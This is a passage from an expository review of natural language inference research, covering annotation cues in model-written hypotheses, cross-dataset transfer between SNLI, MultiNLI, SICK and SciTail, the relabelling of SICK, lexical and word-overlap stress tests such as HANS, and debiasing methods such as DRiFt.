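The language models used the same kinds of easy solution as the workers, but far more often. GPT-4 often wrote contradictions in which people were swimming. "Swimming" occurs 16,281 times in its training hypotheses, and 92% of those occurrences are in contradictions. That is enough for about a third of all its contradictions, whereas "sleeping" accounts for about 3% of SNLI's. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times. Mistral's contradictions often have people sitting on a bench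 instead.

Some cues seem to come from the instructions. SNLI's workers saw "There are animals outdoors" as the example of entailment, and 99% of Mistral's 16,707 uses of "There" are in entailed hypotheses. Llama 2's neutral hypotheses similarly reuse "someone" and "catch" from the example of a neutral sentence.

The writing is so repetitive that a classifier needs very few words. Using only the ten most informative words, Naive Bayes scored more than 60% on each of the three new datasets but barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI.

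Cues learned from human-written hypotheses also work on those written by language models. A hypothesis-only BERT trained on SNLI scored 88% on GPT-4's pairs, 16 points higher than on SNLI. If researchers use model-written pairs as a new target dataset, a model can therefore do better on the target than on the source without ever seeing a premise. The cues were less useful in the other direction, as classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses scored much lower on SNLI than on another language model's pairs.

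The experiment used a single prompt, no filtering, and language models from 2023. Unlike the models, SNLI's workers could ask questions and had an FAQ with instructions not to reuse sentences. Each model wrote its hypotheses for one caption without access to those it had written for others. Showing a model its earlier hypotheses, or filtering out repeated phrases, might eliminate many of the cues.

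## Training on one dataset and testing on another

In 2015, a network that Bowman and colleagues had trained on SNLI scored 46.7% on SICK, about ten points less than it would have scored by always answering "neutral". A few years later, larger direct-transfer experiments tested a range of neural networks, and then encoder models such as BERT. Researchers still rely on the results, although these models are small and old by current standards. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* cites one of the experiments as its evidence that BERT gets much less accurate on inferences unlike those in its training data.

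### Six models and three datasets

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran that experiment. They trained six models on SNLI, on MultiNLI and on the two combined, and then tested them on datasets they had not seen. They did not train on SICK because it is small, and they left out SciTail because it has only two labels. The models cover the main designs of the time:

- BiLSTM-max and HBMP turn each sentence into a vector separately, then compare the vectors.
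- ESIM compares the two sentences word by word. KIM does this too, with extra information about how words are related from WordNet, a database of English words.
- ESIM + ELMo is ESIM with word vectors from a pretrained language model.
- BERT is itself a pretrained language model and reads both sentences together.

In this table of their results, each arrow points from the training dataset to the test dataset, and "both" means SNLI and MultiNLI combined. All figures are percentages. The MultiNLI scores are for its matched development pairs, because the labels of its test pairs are not public.

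| Model | SNLI → SNLI | SNLI → MultiNLI | SNLI → SICK | MultiNLI → MultiNLI | MultiNLI → SNLI | MultiNLI → SICK | Both → SICK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-max | 86.1 | 55.7 | 54.5 | 73.1 | 63.8 | 54.1 | 54.5 |
| HBMP | 86.6 | 56.3 | 53.1 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 54.1 | 55.0 |
| ESIM | 88.0 | 59.2 | 54.3 | 76.8 | 66.4 | 47.9 | 54.5 |
| KIM | 88.6 | 61.7 | 55.8 | 77.3 | 68.5 | 50.9 | 54.6 |
| ESIM + ELMo | 88.6 | 64.2 | 56.7 | 80.2 | 69.1 | 51.4 | 57.1 |
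| BERT | 90.4 | 75.5 | 56.9 | 84.0 | 80.4 | 55.0 | 59.1 |

Across the 30 transfer results, accuracy is on average 24.9 points lower than the same model's in-dataset accuracy. The drop averages 29.9 points for the 18 results on SICK and 17.2 points for the 12 between SNLI and MultiNLI, so the overall average depends heavily on the choice of test datasets.

BERT beats ESIM by only 2.4 points on SNLI. When the same SNLI-trained models are tested on MultiNLI, BERT's lead grows to 16.3 points, so most of the difference between them was not visible in their SNLI scores. On SICK, however, the lead is only 2.6 points. Whatever BERT gained from pretraining helped it transfer from SNLI to MultiNLI, which was made in the same way, but did little for it on SICK, even though SICK's sentences look much more like SNLI's than MultiNLI's do. Tsuchiya found that only 0.15% of the words in SICK's test pairs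 are missing from SNLI's training pairs.

More varied training data did not help much either. Adding MultiNLI's 393,000 pairs to SNLI's raised the average SICK score of the six models from 55.2% to 55.8%. BERT gained the most, 2.2 points, and KIM lost 1.2.

### Two ways to measure a fall

The size of a fall depends on what the transfer score is compared with. Write *A*(*s* → *t*) for the accuracy of a model trained on dataset *s* and tested on dataset *t*. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compare each model with its own in-dataset accuracy, which gives what we can call the source fall:

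source fall = *A*(*s* → *s*) − *A*(*s* → *t*)

The alternative is to compare it with the same kind of model trained on the target, which gives the target gap:

target gap = *A*(*t* → *t*) − *A*(*s* → *t*)

When BERT is trained on MultiNLI and tested on SNLI, the source fall is 84.0 − 80.4 = 3.6 points and the target gap is 90.4 − 80.4 = 10.0 points. These figures differ by 6.4 points because BERT's two in-dataset scores differ by that amount. SNLI is the easier dataset, so the source fall combines the accuracy the model loses on unfamiliar data with the smaller amount it regains because the pairs are simpler.

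The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion:

| Transfer | Source fall, average of six models | Target gap, average of six models | Source fall, BERT | Target gap, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → MultiNLI | 26.0 | 15.3 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| MultiNLI → SNLI | 8.5 | 19.1 | 3.6 | 10.0 |

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis observe that models transfer better from MultiNLI to SNLI than the other way, and conclude that training on several genres helps. The source falls suggest this, but for all six models the target gap is larger from MultiNLI to SNLI than from SNLI to MultiNLI. By that measure, SNLI was the better dataset to train on, perhaps partly because its training set is 40% larger.

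For any pair of datasets, the two source falls have the same sum as the two target gaps, because both sums use the same four accuracies. For BERT the sum is 18.5 points (source falls of 14.9 and 3.6, target gaps of 8.5 and 10.0), and for ESIM it is 39.2. This sum does not depend on which dataset is easier, so it is a fairer way to compare models than either source fall alone.

When models are tested on the same target dataset, it is simplest to compare their accuracies on it. Models trained on MultiNLI were on average three points less accurate on SICK than models trained on SNLI. Their accuracy fell less from the source test set to SICK (25.2 points on average against 32.8) because it was lower on the source test set. KIM was more accurate than ESIM in all five transfers, by 0.1 to 3.0 points. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis nevertheless conclude that KIM's extra knowledge did not help it generalise,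 because its accuracy fell about as much as the other models' did.

Some researchers report drops in accuracy as percentages of the original score. In their paper on *WikiCheck*, a fact-checking tool for Wikipedia, Trokhymovych and Saez-Trumper (2021) describe a "27% drop" for a model whose accuracy fell 23.7 percentage points, from 86.9% on SNLI to 63.2% on MultiNLI. Their models encode the two sentences separately to save time. A BERT model that works this way fell from 85.2% on SNLI to about 60% on MultiNLI, close to ESIM's score, while the BERT model that encoded both sentences together scored 75.5%. BERT's good transfer between these datasets therefore seems to depend on comparing the sentences while encoding them, as well as on pretraining.

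The target gap also has drawbacks. It requires a model trained on the target dataset, and that model may have learned the dataset's cues and label convention. Part of the gap may therefore be unrelated to inference.

### What a score of 57% on SICK means

BERT scored 56.9% on SICK, which is what always answering "neutral" would score on the same 9,840 pairs. This makes the model useless for labeling such pairs, but it may still have learned something from SNLI that applies to SICK.

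Choosing to always answer "neutral" on SICK requires knowing that it is the most common label there. A model trained on SNLI can't learn this, because SNLI's labels are equally common. If the model ignored the sentences and gave each label a third of the time, it would score 33.3%. BERT scored much higher, so its answers must carry some information about the correct labels.

BERT reached 56.9%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis print five of its errors for this transfer, three where it answered "contradiction" and two where it answered "neutral". Some of the errors are defensible. For example, BERT answered "contradiction" for a pair in which a young child is running over fallen leaves and a young child is lying on a gravel road, which is correct if both sentences describe the same child. Other errors are clearly wrong. BERT also answered "contradiction" for "The man is being knocked off of a horse"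 and "Someone is falling off a horse", where the first sentence entails the second, and "neutral" for a pair in which no one is typing and someone is typing on a keyboard, which is a contradiction. Five examples are too few to show how common each kind of error is.

An encoder can score well on SICK after training on it. Feng and Bikakis (2026), in *Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, fine-tuned MiniLM, which has 33 million parameters to BERT's 110 million, on 3,722 SICK pairs. Over three seeds, it averaged 87.1% on the SICK test set and correctly labeled between 84% and 88% of the pairs in each class. The BERT that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained on SNLI had almost 150 times as many training pairs but scored 30 points lower on SICK. They trained no model on SICK, so this difference is the closest available estimate of how much better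 their BERT would have scored if trained on SICK, although the encoders and test pairs differ.

### Fourteen target datasets

Zhang and colleagues trained nine neural networks on SNLI and tested them on 14 other datasets, including SciTail. They compared these networks with the majority baseline, a hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and a random forest. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which uses a series of yes-or-no tests to predict a pair's label, and the most common prediction becomes the forest's answer.

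The random forest never sees the words themselves. Its input for each pair is 19 numbers that describe how similar the two sentences are:

- four measures of how many word sequences they share, for sequences of one to four words
- two measures of the difference in length
- seven scores for how closely the strings of letters match
- one estimate of how far the words of one sentence are in meaning from those of the other
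- five distances between the averages of the sentences' word vectors

These are the results for SNLI, three of the targets and the average of all 14:

| Model, trained on SNLI | SNLI | MultiNLI, matched | SICK | SciTail | Average of 14 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline (no training) | 32.8% | 31.8% | 56.8% | 62.9% | 47.1% |
| Hypothesis only | 66.9% | 43.7% | 34.3% | 56.0% | 45.8% |
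| Random forest | 54.0% | 45.4% | 45.7% | 70.2% | 53.2% |
| LSTM | 72.7% | 45.0% | 42.0% | 60.8% | 49.0% |
| InferSent | 83.7% | 54.4% | 54.0% | 61.9% | 52.7% |
| DiSAN | 84.3% | 55.9% | 50.8% | 58.1% | 52.1% |
| HBMP | 84.2% | 57.0% | 51.5% | 62.0% | 54.2% |
| Decomposable attention | 83.1% | 58.0% | 50.6% | 62.9% | 54.2% |
| BiMPM | 84.3% | 59.0% | 49.6% | 55.3% | 55.2% |
| DIIN | 86.1% | 60.3% | 52.6% | 59.8% | 55.3% |
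| ESIM | 87.5% | 62.2% | 57.0% | 53.7% | 56.0% |
| BERT | 90.6% | 73.7% | 56.4% | 64.2% | 62.2% |

The hypothesis-only row shows how well SNLI's hypothesis cues transfer to other datasets. They help on MultiNLI, where the model beats the majority baseline by 12 points. On SICK the model scores 34.3%, about what random guessing among the three labels would give. BERT scores 56.4% on SICK, 22 points higher, so those cues can't explain most of its correct answers there.

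The models that score highest on SNLI also tend to score highest on MultiNLI, but their advantage hardly carries over to SciTail. ESIM has the lowest score on SciTail, although only BERT beats it on SNLI. BERT is the only network above SciTail's majority baseline, and its 1.3-point lead is too small to rely on because so many of the test pairs share a hypothesis.

The source fall is especially misleading for simple models like these, because a small fall is a good sign only if the model started with a high score. The random forest's average on the 14 targets is only 0.8 points below its SNLI score, while BERT's is 28.4 points below. By this measure, the random forest generalises almost perfectly, and the majority baseline does better still, scoring 14.3 points higher on the targets than on SNLI.

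### The random forest's lead on SciTail

The random forest scored 70.2% on SciTail, six points more than BERT, after learning only how similarity relates to entailment in photo captions. A 20-parameter word-overlap model scored about the same when Khot and colleagues trained it on SciTail itself. The relation between similarity and entailment seems to be almost the same in science text as in captions. A score of 70% on SciTail therefore does not show that an SNLI-trained model can infer, even though it is seven points above the majority baseline.

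The comparison also shows that BERT made poor use of an easy signal. It did worse than the random forest, even though it was given the same sentences and has far more capacity. Either it didn't learn the signal from SNLI, or other things it learned there overrode it.

The random forest beats BERT on only two of the 14 targets: SciTail and SPR, a dataset about the roles people and things play in events. It trails BERT by 9 points on average and by almost 37 on SNLI, so these results don't show that similarity measures work better for inference in general.

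BERT's low SciTail score may also be partly due to how Zhang and colleagues converted BERT's labels. They dropped the contradiction probability, so BERT's answer could depend on two tiny remaining probabilities. This problem affects a random forest less if its trees spread their votes over all three labels, as they probably do in a model that is right on only 54% of SNLI.

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, counted every "contradiction" answer as "neutral" instead. Two of their SNLI-trained models are the same kinds that Zhang and colleagues tested:

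| Model | SICK, Zhang and colleagues | SICK, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | SciTail, Zhang and colleagues | SciTail, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 54.0% | 54.1% | 61.9% | 64.3% |
| BERT | 56.4% | 57.1% | 64.2% | 67.6% |

On SICK, whose labels need no conversion, the two studies agree to within a point. On SciTail, the models that counted contradictions as neutral scored two to three points higher. The real difference is probably larger, since the majority baseline is 60.3% on SciTail's official test set and 62.9% on Zhang and colleagues' test pairs. If Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used the official set, their BERT beat the majority baseline by about seven points instead of one. The training runs also differed, so the label rule may not explain the whole difference. Even so, 67.6% is below the random forest's score.

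Models trained on SciTail do much better than any of these. HBMP and InferSent reached 86.0% and 85.1% after training on it, so their target gaps are about 24 and 23 points.

### Later encoder models

Newer encoders and better training methods have improved transfer between SNLI and MultiNLI without improving transfer to SICK. In *Uncertainty-Aware Natural Language Inference with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, Talman, Celikkanat and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa with weight averaging, using five random seeds per experiment. Weight averaging saves the model's weights after each pass through the training data and uses their average as the final model. Earlier work had suggested that averaged weights generalise better because they depend less on where training stops.

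| Transfer | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with averaged weights | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → SNLI | 90.8% | 91.5% | +0.7 |
| MultiNLI → MultiNLI | 86.5% | 87.6% | +1.1 |
| SNLI → MultiNLI | 77.3% | 79.7% | +2.4 |
| MultiNLI → SNLI | 82.8% | 84.2% | +1.3 |
| SNLI → SICK | 57.1% | 57.1% | 0.0 |
| MultiNLI → SICK | 56.6% | 56.2% | −0.5 |

Averaging improved generalisation between SNLI and MultiNLI, helping more when models moved from one to the other than it did within either dataset. On SICK, any change was within the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 0.9 points for ordinary fine-tuning. A more elaborate version, which averages the predictions of 20 slightly different models, did no better on SICK. Talman and colleagues conclude that SNLI and MultiNLI are not a good fit for SICK.

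RoBERTa's results also weaken the case that SNLI is better preparation for MultiNLI than the reverse. Its target gap is 9.2 points when it is trained on SNLI and tested on MultiNLI, and 8.0 points in the other direction. For the six earlier models, the gap was larger from MultiNLI to SNLI.

In four separate studies, SNLI-trained encoders have scored between 56.4% and 57.1% on SICK:

| Training data | Encoder | Source | SICK accuracy |
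|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | BERT | Talman and Chatzikyriakidis | 56.9% |
| SNLI | BERT | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 57.1% |
| SNLI | BERT | Zhang and colleagues | 56.4% |
| SNLI | RoBERTa | Talman and colleagues | 57.1% |
| MultiNLI | BERT | Talman and Chatzikyriakidis | 55.0% |
| MultiNLI | RoBERTa | Talman and colleagues | 56.6% |
| SNLI and MultiNLI | BERT | Talman and Chatzikyriakidis | 59.1% |
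| 3,722 SICK pairs | MiniLM | Feng and Bikakis | 87.1% |

The agreement makes it unlikely that a bad training run or a programming error caused the low scores. The scores are probably so close to the majority baseline by coincidence, because BERT does not answer "neutral" to every SICK example.

Training on far fewer pairs gives a different picture. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2021), in *Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, trained BERT on only 6,000 pairs from SNLI or MultiNLI:

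| Training data | SICK | SciTail |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 SNLI pairs | 48.5% | 62.3% |
| 6,000 MultiNLI pairs | 59.2% | 72.6% |

With equal amounts of training data, MultiNLI was a better source than SNLI by more than ten points on both SICK and SciTail. The SICK result is surprising, because SNLI consists of the same kind of captions as SICK. BERT's score on SICK was also higher than the 55.0% it reached after training on all of MultiNLI, so 65 times as much data from the same source did not help. On SciTail, BERT trained on MultiNLI beat the random forest's 70.2%, so its poor SciTail results in the earlier experiments reflect the choice of SNLI as a source as much as they reflect the encoder.

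The same study tested a way of limiting how much information about the sentences reaches the classifier. With 6,000 MultiNLI training pairs, this raised accuracy to 69.2% on SICK and 75.7% on SciTail. These scores are not strictly direct transfer, because Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used labelled pairs from each target dataset to choose the best of 22 combinations of settings for the method. Ordinary BERT kept its default settings.

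### Training on SICK or SciTail

Few researchers have tested models trained on SICK on other datasets. Feng and Bikakis, for example, trained on SICK but did not run such a test.

SICK may be large enough to train on before testing on another dataset. It has more than 4,000 training pairs, and when Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on 1,000 SNLI pairs, it averaged 74.7% on SNLI.

SICK's contradictions are a more likely obstacle. Most of them contain a negative word such as "not", but very few of SNLI's do, so a model that learned from SICK to identify contradictions by these words would miss nearly all of those in SNLI.

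In cross-dataset experiments, researchers have mainly used SciTail for testing rather than training. The closest test in the other direction is Yin and colleagues' experiment, in which a pre-BERT model did better on RTE-5 after training on SciTail than after training on SNLI. This suggests that SciTail may be useful for training despite its small size, but we can't infer from it how a SciTail-trained encoder would do on photo captions.

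## Finding out why accuracy falls

An encoder trained on SNLI scores about 30 points lower on SICK than one trained on SICK. Unfamiliar subject matter, a different label convention, wrong labels and dataset-specific cues could each cause a fall like this. To test for one cause, a researcher has to change it while keeping the others as constant as possible.

| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep | Sign that it matters |
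|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | The subject of the source dataset | The target, and the way people made the source | Accuracy on the target changes |
| Label convention or wrong labels | The labels of the target | The sentences and the model | Accuracy rises under the new labels |
| Cues | A word or the word order, so that the cue suggests the wrong label | Subject matter, vocabulary and convention | Accuracy falls on the changed pairs |
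| Cues | The training method, so that the model gains less from using them | The training pairs | Accuracy on the target rises |

### Subject matter

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hoped their choice of datasets would show whether accuracy depends more on how a dataset was collected or on what its sentences are about. BERT trained on SNLI scored 18.6 points higher on MultiNLI, which shares SNLI's collection method, than on SICK, which shares SNLI's subject matter. The collection method therefore seems to matter more.

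This comparison is weak, though, because SICK also differs from MultiNLI in having a different label convention, a far higher proportion of neutral pairs and more labels that are doubtful. With only one dataset of each kind, any peculiarity of SICK will look like an effect of how it was constructed.

It's better to keep the test set fixed and change what the training sentences are about. BERT did only 1.9 points better on SICK after training on SNLI than after training on MultiNLI, whose sentences are mostly about other subjects. If familiar subject matter were important, we would expect a bigger difference.

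Transfer in the other direction gives a similar result. Kalouli and colleagues trained two encoders on SICK as part of their 2023 relabelling project and tested them on SNLI and MultiNLI:

| Encoder trained on SICK | SICK | SNLI | MultiNLI, matched | MultiNLI, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.3% | 44.8% | 43.9% | 46.0% |
| RoBERTa | 90.5% | 52.2% | 51.4% | 52.7% |

Both encoders did about as well on MultiNLI as on SNLI, even though SNLI shares SICK's subject matter and is easier for most models. SICK's small size can't be the main reason for the low scores, since BERT does much better on SNLI after training on even fewer SNLI pairs.

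Kalouli and colleagues suggest that the encoders had trouble with fragments such as "boy in field", which SICK doesn't contain. This may explain some of the errors on SNLI. But by an automatic parser's counts, at most 37% of SNLI's pairs contain a fragment, and BERT got 55% of the pairs wrong, so fragments can't explain all of its errors.

SNLI and SICK may even share some captions. SICK uses two captions for each of 750 photos, so the two datasets can share at most 1,500 captions, or 0.9% of those in Flickr30k, the source of SNLI's premises. The overlap could be a much larger share of SICK, since photo captions make up about half of its original descriptions and the rest describe videos. Matching SNLI's premises against the original captions that accompany SICK's sentences would give the exact number.

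Shared captions should make transfer easier, if they have any effect. A simple check is to score an SNLI-trained model separately on the SICK pairs that come from photos and those that come from videos. If the scores are similar, familiarity with the captions isn't helping.

### Relabelling SICK

Most of SICK's 611 one-way contradictions seem to result from the lack of a rule about whether two sentences describe the same event. Kalouli, Real and de Paiva examined 108 of these pairs in *Textual Inference* and attributed 81 to the missing rule.

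They also checked all 1,513 pairs in which the first sentence entails the second but not the reverse. They judged 178 of the labels wrong, or 12%. Here the missing rule was responsible for only two pairs, and 148 were plain errors. The others included a few interesting cases:

- A cartoon airplane is landing, so a plane is landing. (Is a cartoon airplane a plane?)
- Teams are playing football, so they are playing soccer. (This depends on the country.)
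- Someone is muting the microphone in front of "the talking parrot", so a parrot is speaking. (It may just be a parrot that can talk.)

Most of SICK's doubtful contradiction labels therefore reflect a labelling convention, and most of its doubtful entailment labels are mistakes. A model with perfect judgement would lose points on both, so a low score on SICK needs checking for both problems.

Corrections are open to dispute as well. *MonaLog* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which presents a logic-based system for NLI, used a version of SICK in which Kalouli's team had checked 3,016 pairs and changed 409 labels, including 198 from entailment to neutral and 190 from neutral to contradiction. When two members of Hu's team rechecked the 409 pairs, they agreed with the new label for only 246 (60%).

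For the 2023 paper, Kalouli and colleagues relabelled the whole dataset. They first ran five logic-based programs on every pair. These programs output "entailment" or "contradiction" only if they find a proof, so the team accepted those labels when at least three programs matched the original label. They accepted "neutral" only when all five did. This settled about 6,800 pairs, and three people labelled each of the other 3,138 by hand.

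The annotators could give a pair two labels, one by strict logic and one by common sense. If a woman is cutting a tomato, for example, it doesn't strictly follow that she is slicing it, but most people would assume so. Only 307 pairs ended up with two different labels. The table compares the original labels with the strict ones:

| Original label | Now entailment | Now neutral | Now contradiction |
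|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 2,537 | 241 | 36 |
| Neutral | 49 | 4,801 | 699 |
| Contradiction | 5 | 34 | 1,413 |

Another 112 pairs have no new label because a sentence is ungrammatical or absurd. Of the rest, 1,064 changed label, which is about 11% of SICK (Kalouli and colleagues put the share at around 9%). Two thirds of the changes turn a neutral pair into a contradiction, as we would expect from the team's guidelines. The team assumes that both sentences describe the same event where that is plausible, so "A woman is walking" contradicts "A man is walking".

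An SNLI-trained model probably makes many of the same changes. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report an error by a BERT model trained on MultiNLI, which answered "contradiction" for a pair of sentences in which a cowboy on a horse corners a barrel and a cowgirl does the same. SICK labels the pair neutral, but BERT's answer fits the new guidelines better.

### What the new labels do to scores

Relabelling lets researchers measure directly how much label disagreement lowers accuracy, because the sentences stay the same. Kalouli and colleagues trained encoders on SICK's original labels and tested them on both the original and relabelled versions of the test set. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 83.9% on the relabelled version, and BERT's fell from 85.3% to 80.6%. A model can therefore lose five to seven points even when the test contains no unfamiliar kinds of sentence.

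The loss comes from 575 test pairs whose label changed. RoBERTa gave the new strict label for only 19.5% of them, compared with 92.4% of the pairs whose label stayed the same. After training on the strict labels, RoBERTa got 57.2% of the changed pairs right, but BERT got only 29.4%. These pairs are evidently hard as well as badly labelled, which fits the two teams' frequent disagreements about such cases.

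For a model trained on SNLI, the new labels can raise accuracy on SICK by at most 11 points, about a third of the 30-point gap. The increase reaches 11 points only if the model already gives the new label for every pair that changed.

Label convention as a whole could account for more than this. SNLI's one-photo rule makes even unrelated scenes contradict each other, whereas Kalouli and colleagues' guidelines for the new labels leave such pairs neutral when the sentences seem to describe different events. The automatic step would usually have kept "neutral" too, because the logic-based programs can't prove a contradiction between unrelated sentences.

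SICK has 2,175 neutral pairs with a relatedness score below 3, which is 22% of the dataset. A model that learned SNLI's rule in training and applied it to all of these pairs would lose 22 points of accuracy.

Changing the labels of the source dataset had mixed effects. When Kalouli and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the common-sense labels instead of the original ones, its accuracy rose from 52.7% to 59.7% on MultiNLI's mismatched pairs but only from 52.2% to 53.0% on SNLI. BERT's accuracy fell by about a point on each.

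### Changing one word

The experiments so far change the labels or the source and leave the sentences alone. To find out what a model has learned from SNLI, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, changed the sentences instead. They took premises from SNLI's training set and replaced one word or short phrase to make each hypothesis:

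- "The man is holding a saxophone" becomes "The man is holding an electric guitar" (contradiction).
- "A little girl is very sad" becomes "A little girl is very unhappy" (entailment).
- "A couple drinking wine" becomes "A couple drinking champagne" (neutral).

Every replacement word occurs in SNLI's training data. The team replaced words automatically using lists of common word pairs, discarded sentences with unusual word combinations and had three workers check each remaining sentence pair under SNLI's one-event rule. The 8,193 sentence pairs therefore closely match SNLI in subject matter, vocabulary and label convention. People find them easier than SNLI's own test pairs, with an estimated accuracy of 94.1% against 87.7%.

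The models of the time found them much harder:

| Model | SNLI test set | New pairs | New pairs, MultiNLI added to training | New pairs, SciTail added to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 84.7% | 51.9% | 65.8% | 49.0% |
| Residual encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% | 68.2% | 60.1% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% | 74.9% | 67.7% |
| KIM | 88.6% | 83.5% | Not tested | Not tested |

Of the 8,193 pairs, 7,164 are contradictions, so a program that always answers "contradiction" would score 87.4%. None of these models scores higher. Glockner and colleagues therefore advise against using the pairs as a general test of NLI. The scores for separate groups of words are more informative than the total.

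ESIM got 96.1% of the colour pairs right, such as "red" and "blue", but only 25.4% of the country pairs and 3.3% of the planet pairs. SNLI's captions often mention colours but rarely planets. ESIM's accuracy was 40.2% on word pairs that never occur on opposite sides of a contradiction in SNLI's training data, 70.6% on pairs that do so one to four times, and 98.5% on pairs that do so at least a hundred times. So it seems to have learned which particular words exclude each other, but not the general rule that someone in one country isn't in another.

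ESIM also scored 99.7% on synonyms. Glockner and colleagues suspect that it did so without recognising them, because nearly all the words in the two sentences match and high overlap suggests entailment.

KIM did so much better because it had extra information from WordNet. If missing word knowledge were the main reason accuracy falls on SICK, KIM should have transferred well there too. It beat ESIM by just 1.5 points, so most of the fall must have another cause.

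### High overlap without entailment

Unlike direct transfer between SNLI, SICK and SciTail, testing on HANS can show whether a model relies on word overlap, because all HANS pairs have complete overlap. McCoy and colleagues generated the 30,000 pairs from 30 templates. The premise entails the hypothesis in only half of the templates.

The templates cover three shortcuts that a model might use: treating a hypothesis as entailed if it reuses the premise's words in any order, if it is an unbroken run of them, or if it is a complete clause or phrase within the premise. These are the results for a BERT that scored 84% on MultiNLI, its training dataset:

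| What the hypothesis reuses | Example without entailment | Entailed pairs right | Other pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in any order | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| An unbroken run of words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| A complete clause | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

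Guessing would get half of the pairs in each column right. ESIM and decomposable attention scored between 1% and 3% on the pairs without entailment, even lower than BERT. Crowd workers scored 75% on the entailed pairs and 77% on the others, so people find some of the sentences confusing but don't lean towards one answer. Three linguists averaged 97%.

MultiNLI has few training examples that contradict the shortcuts. Among pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 labelled entailment and 261 with another label. In 133 of the 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can learn these negation pairs as a special case and keep the shortcut for everything else.

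The same encoder can do better with different training data. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates, BERT got almost every HANS pair right and its MultiNLI score didn't suffer. Memorising the templates could explain some of this, so they repeated the experiment with several templates left out. Accuracy on the omitted templates ranged from 0% to 100%. BERT also improved on short comparisons like "the cat is more cheerful than the dog", which HANS doesn't contain. Where the first sentence didn't entail the second, its accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on short comparisons, but only from 26% to 33% on longer ones.

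All the models in these two experiments date from 2019 or earlier, so their scores don't indicate how current language models would do, but they do help to interpret the transfer results of that period. A model that relied on overlap would mislabel many of SICK's neutral pairs as "entailment", whereas one that applied SNLI's one-event rule would mislabel them as "contradiction".

### Training a model to rely less on cues

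HANS can show that a model uses a cue, but not how much the cue lowers accuracy on a real target dataset. To find that out, researchers can debias the model by changing its training so that it gains less from known cues, then measure transfer again.

One such method is DRiFt, from He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*. It has two steps. The researchers first train a cue model that sees only part of the input, for example the hypothesis, and then freeze it. Next they train the main model on whole pairs, but calculate its loss from the two models' combined prediction:

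P(label) ∝ P_cue(label | hypothesis) × P_main(label | premise, hypothesis)

The sign ∝ means that the products are rescaled to sum to 1 over the three labels. Multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding the scores they are computed from, so the main model only has to supply what the cue model's score leaves out, which is the "residual" in the paper's title. For testing, the researchers use only the main model.

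Suppose the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping", for which the cue model gives contradiction a probability of 0.84 and each other label 0.08. The main model has learned nothing yet and gives each label one third, so the combined probabilities are also 0.84, 0.08 and 0.08. Training raises the main model's score for the correct label in proportion to

push = 1 − P(correct label)

If the pair is a contradiction, the push is 1 − 0.84 = 0.16, compared with 0.67 in ordinary training, which uses only the main model's probability. The main model learns little from this pair because the word "sleeping" is enough to predict the answer. If the pair is an entailment, the push is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92, and the main model learns more than usual because the cue is misleading. When the cue model gives every label the same probability, DRiFt is the same as ordinary training.

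He and colleagues first tried this with an artificial cue. They added a label name to the start of each SNLI hypothesis, usually the correct one in training and a random one in testing. When the added label was reliable for 90% of the training pairs, ordinary models lost about 20 points and DRiFt models lost at most about five.

They then trained BERT on MultiNLI and tested it on HANS. The table gives F1 scores for the pairs without entailment, where random guessing would get about 50:

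| Training | MultiNLI accuracy | Words in any order | Unbroken run | Complete clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| DRiFt, cue model sees the hypothesis | 84.3% | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
| DRiFt, cue model sees overlap and negation | 81.7% | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |

BERT improved a lot on HANS and lost three points or less on MultiNLI. The hypothesis-only version's large gain on reordered words is odd, since a model that never sees the premise can't measure overlap. Part of that gain may be luck, because the HANS scores of ordinary BERT models can vary by dozens of points when only the random seed changes.

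### The effect on transfer

Zhang and colleagues compared DRiFt with four other debiasing methods, all directed at cues in the hypothesis. They applied each method to the same BiLSTM, a simple network that encodes the two sentences separately. They trained it on SNLI and averaged its accuracy over their 14 target datasets.

| Method | How it discourages the use of cues | SNLI | Average of 14 targets |
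|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | It doesn't | 79.6% | 49.4% |
| Weighting | Gives less weight to pairs that the cues make easy | 75.4% | 49.9% |
| Adversarial training | Penalises hypothesis encodings that reveal the label | 78.4% | 50.5% |
| Learned-Mixin+H | Learned-Mixin with a penalty that keeps the cue model in use | 55.0% | 51.0% |
| Learned-Mixin | DRiFt with a learned degree of trust in the cue model | 56.4% | 51.1% |
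| DRiFt | Trains on what the cue model leaves unexplained | 71.3% | 52.7% |

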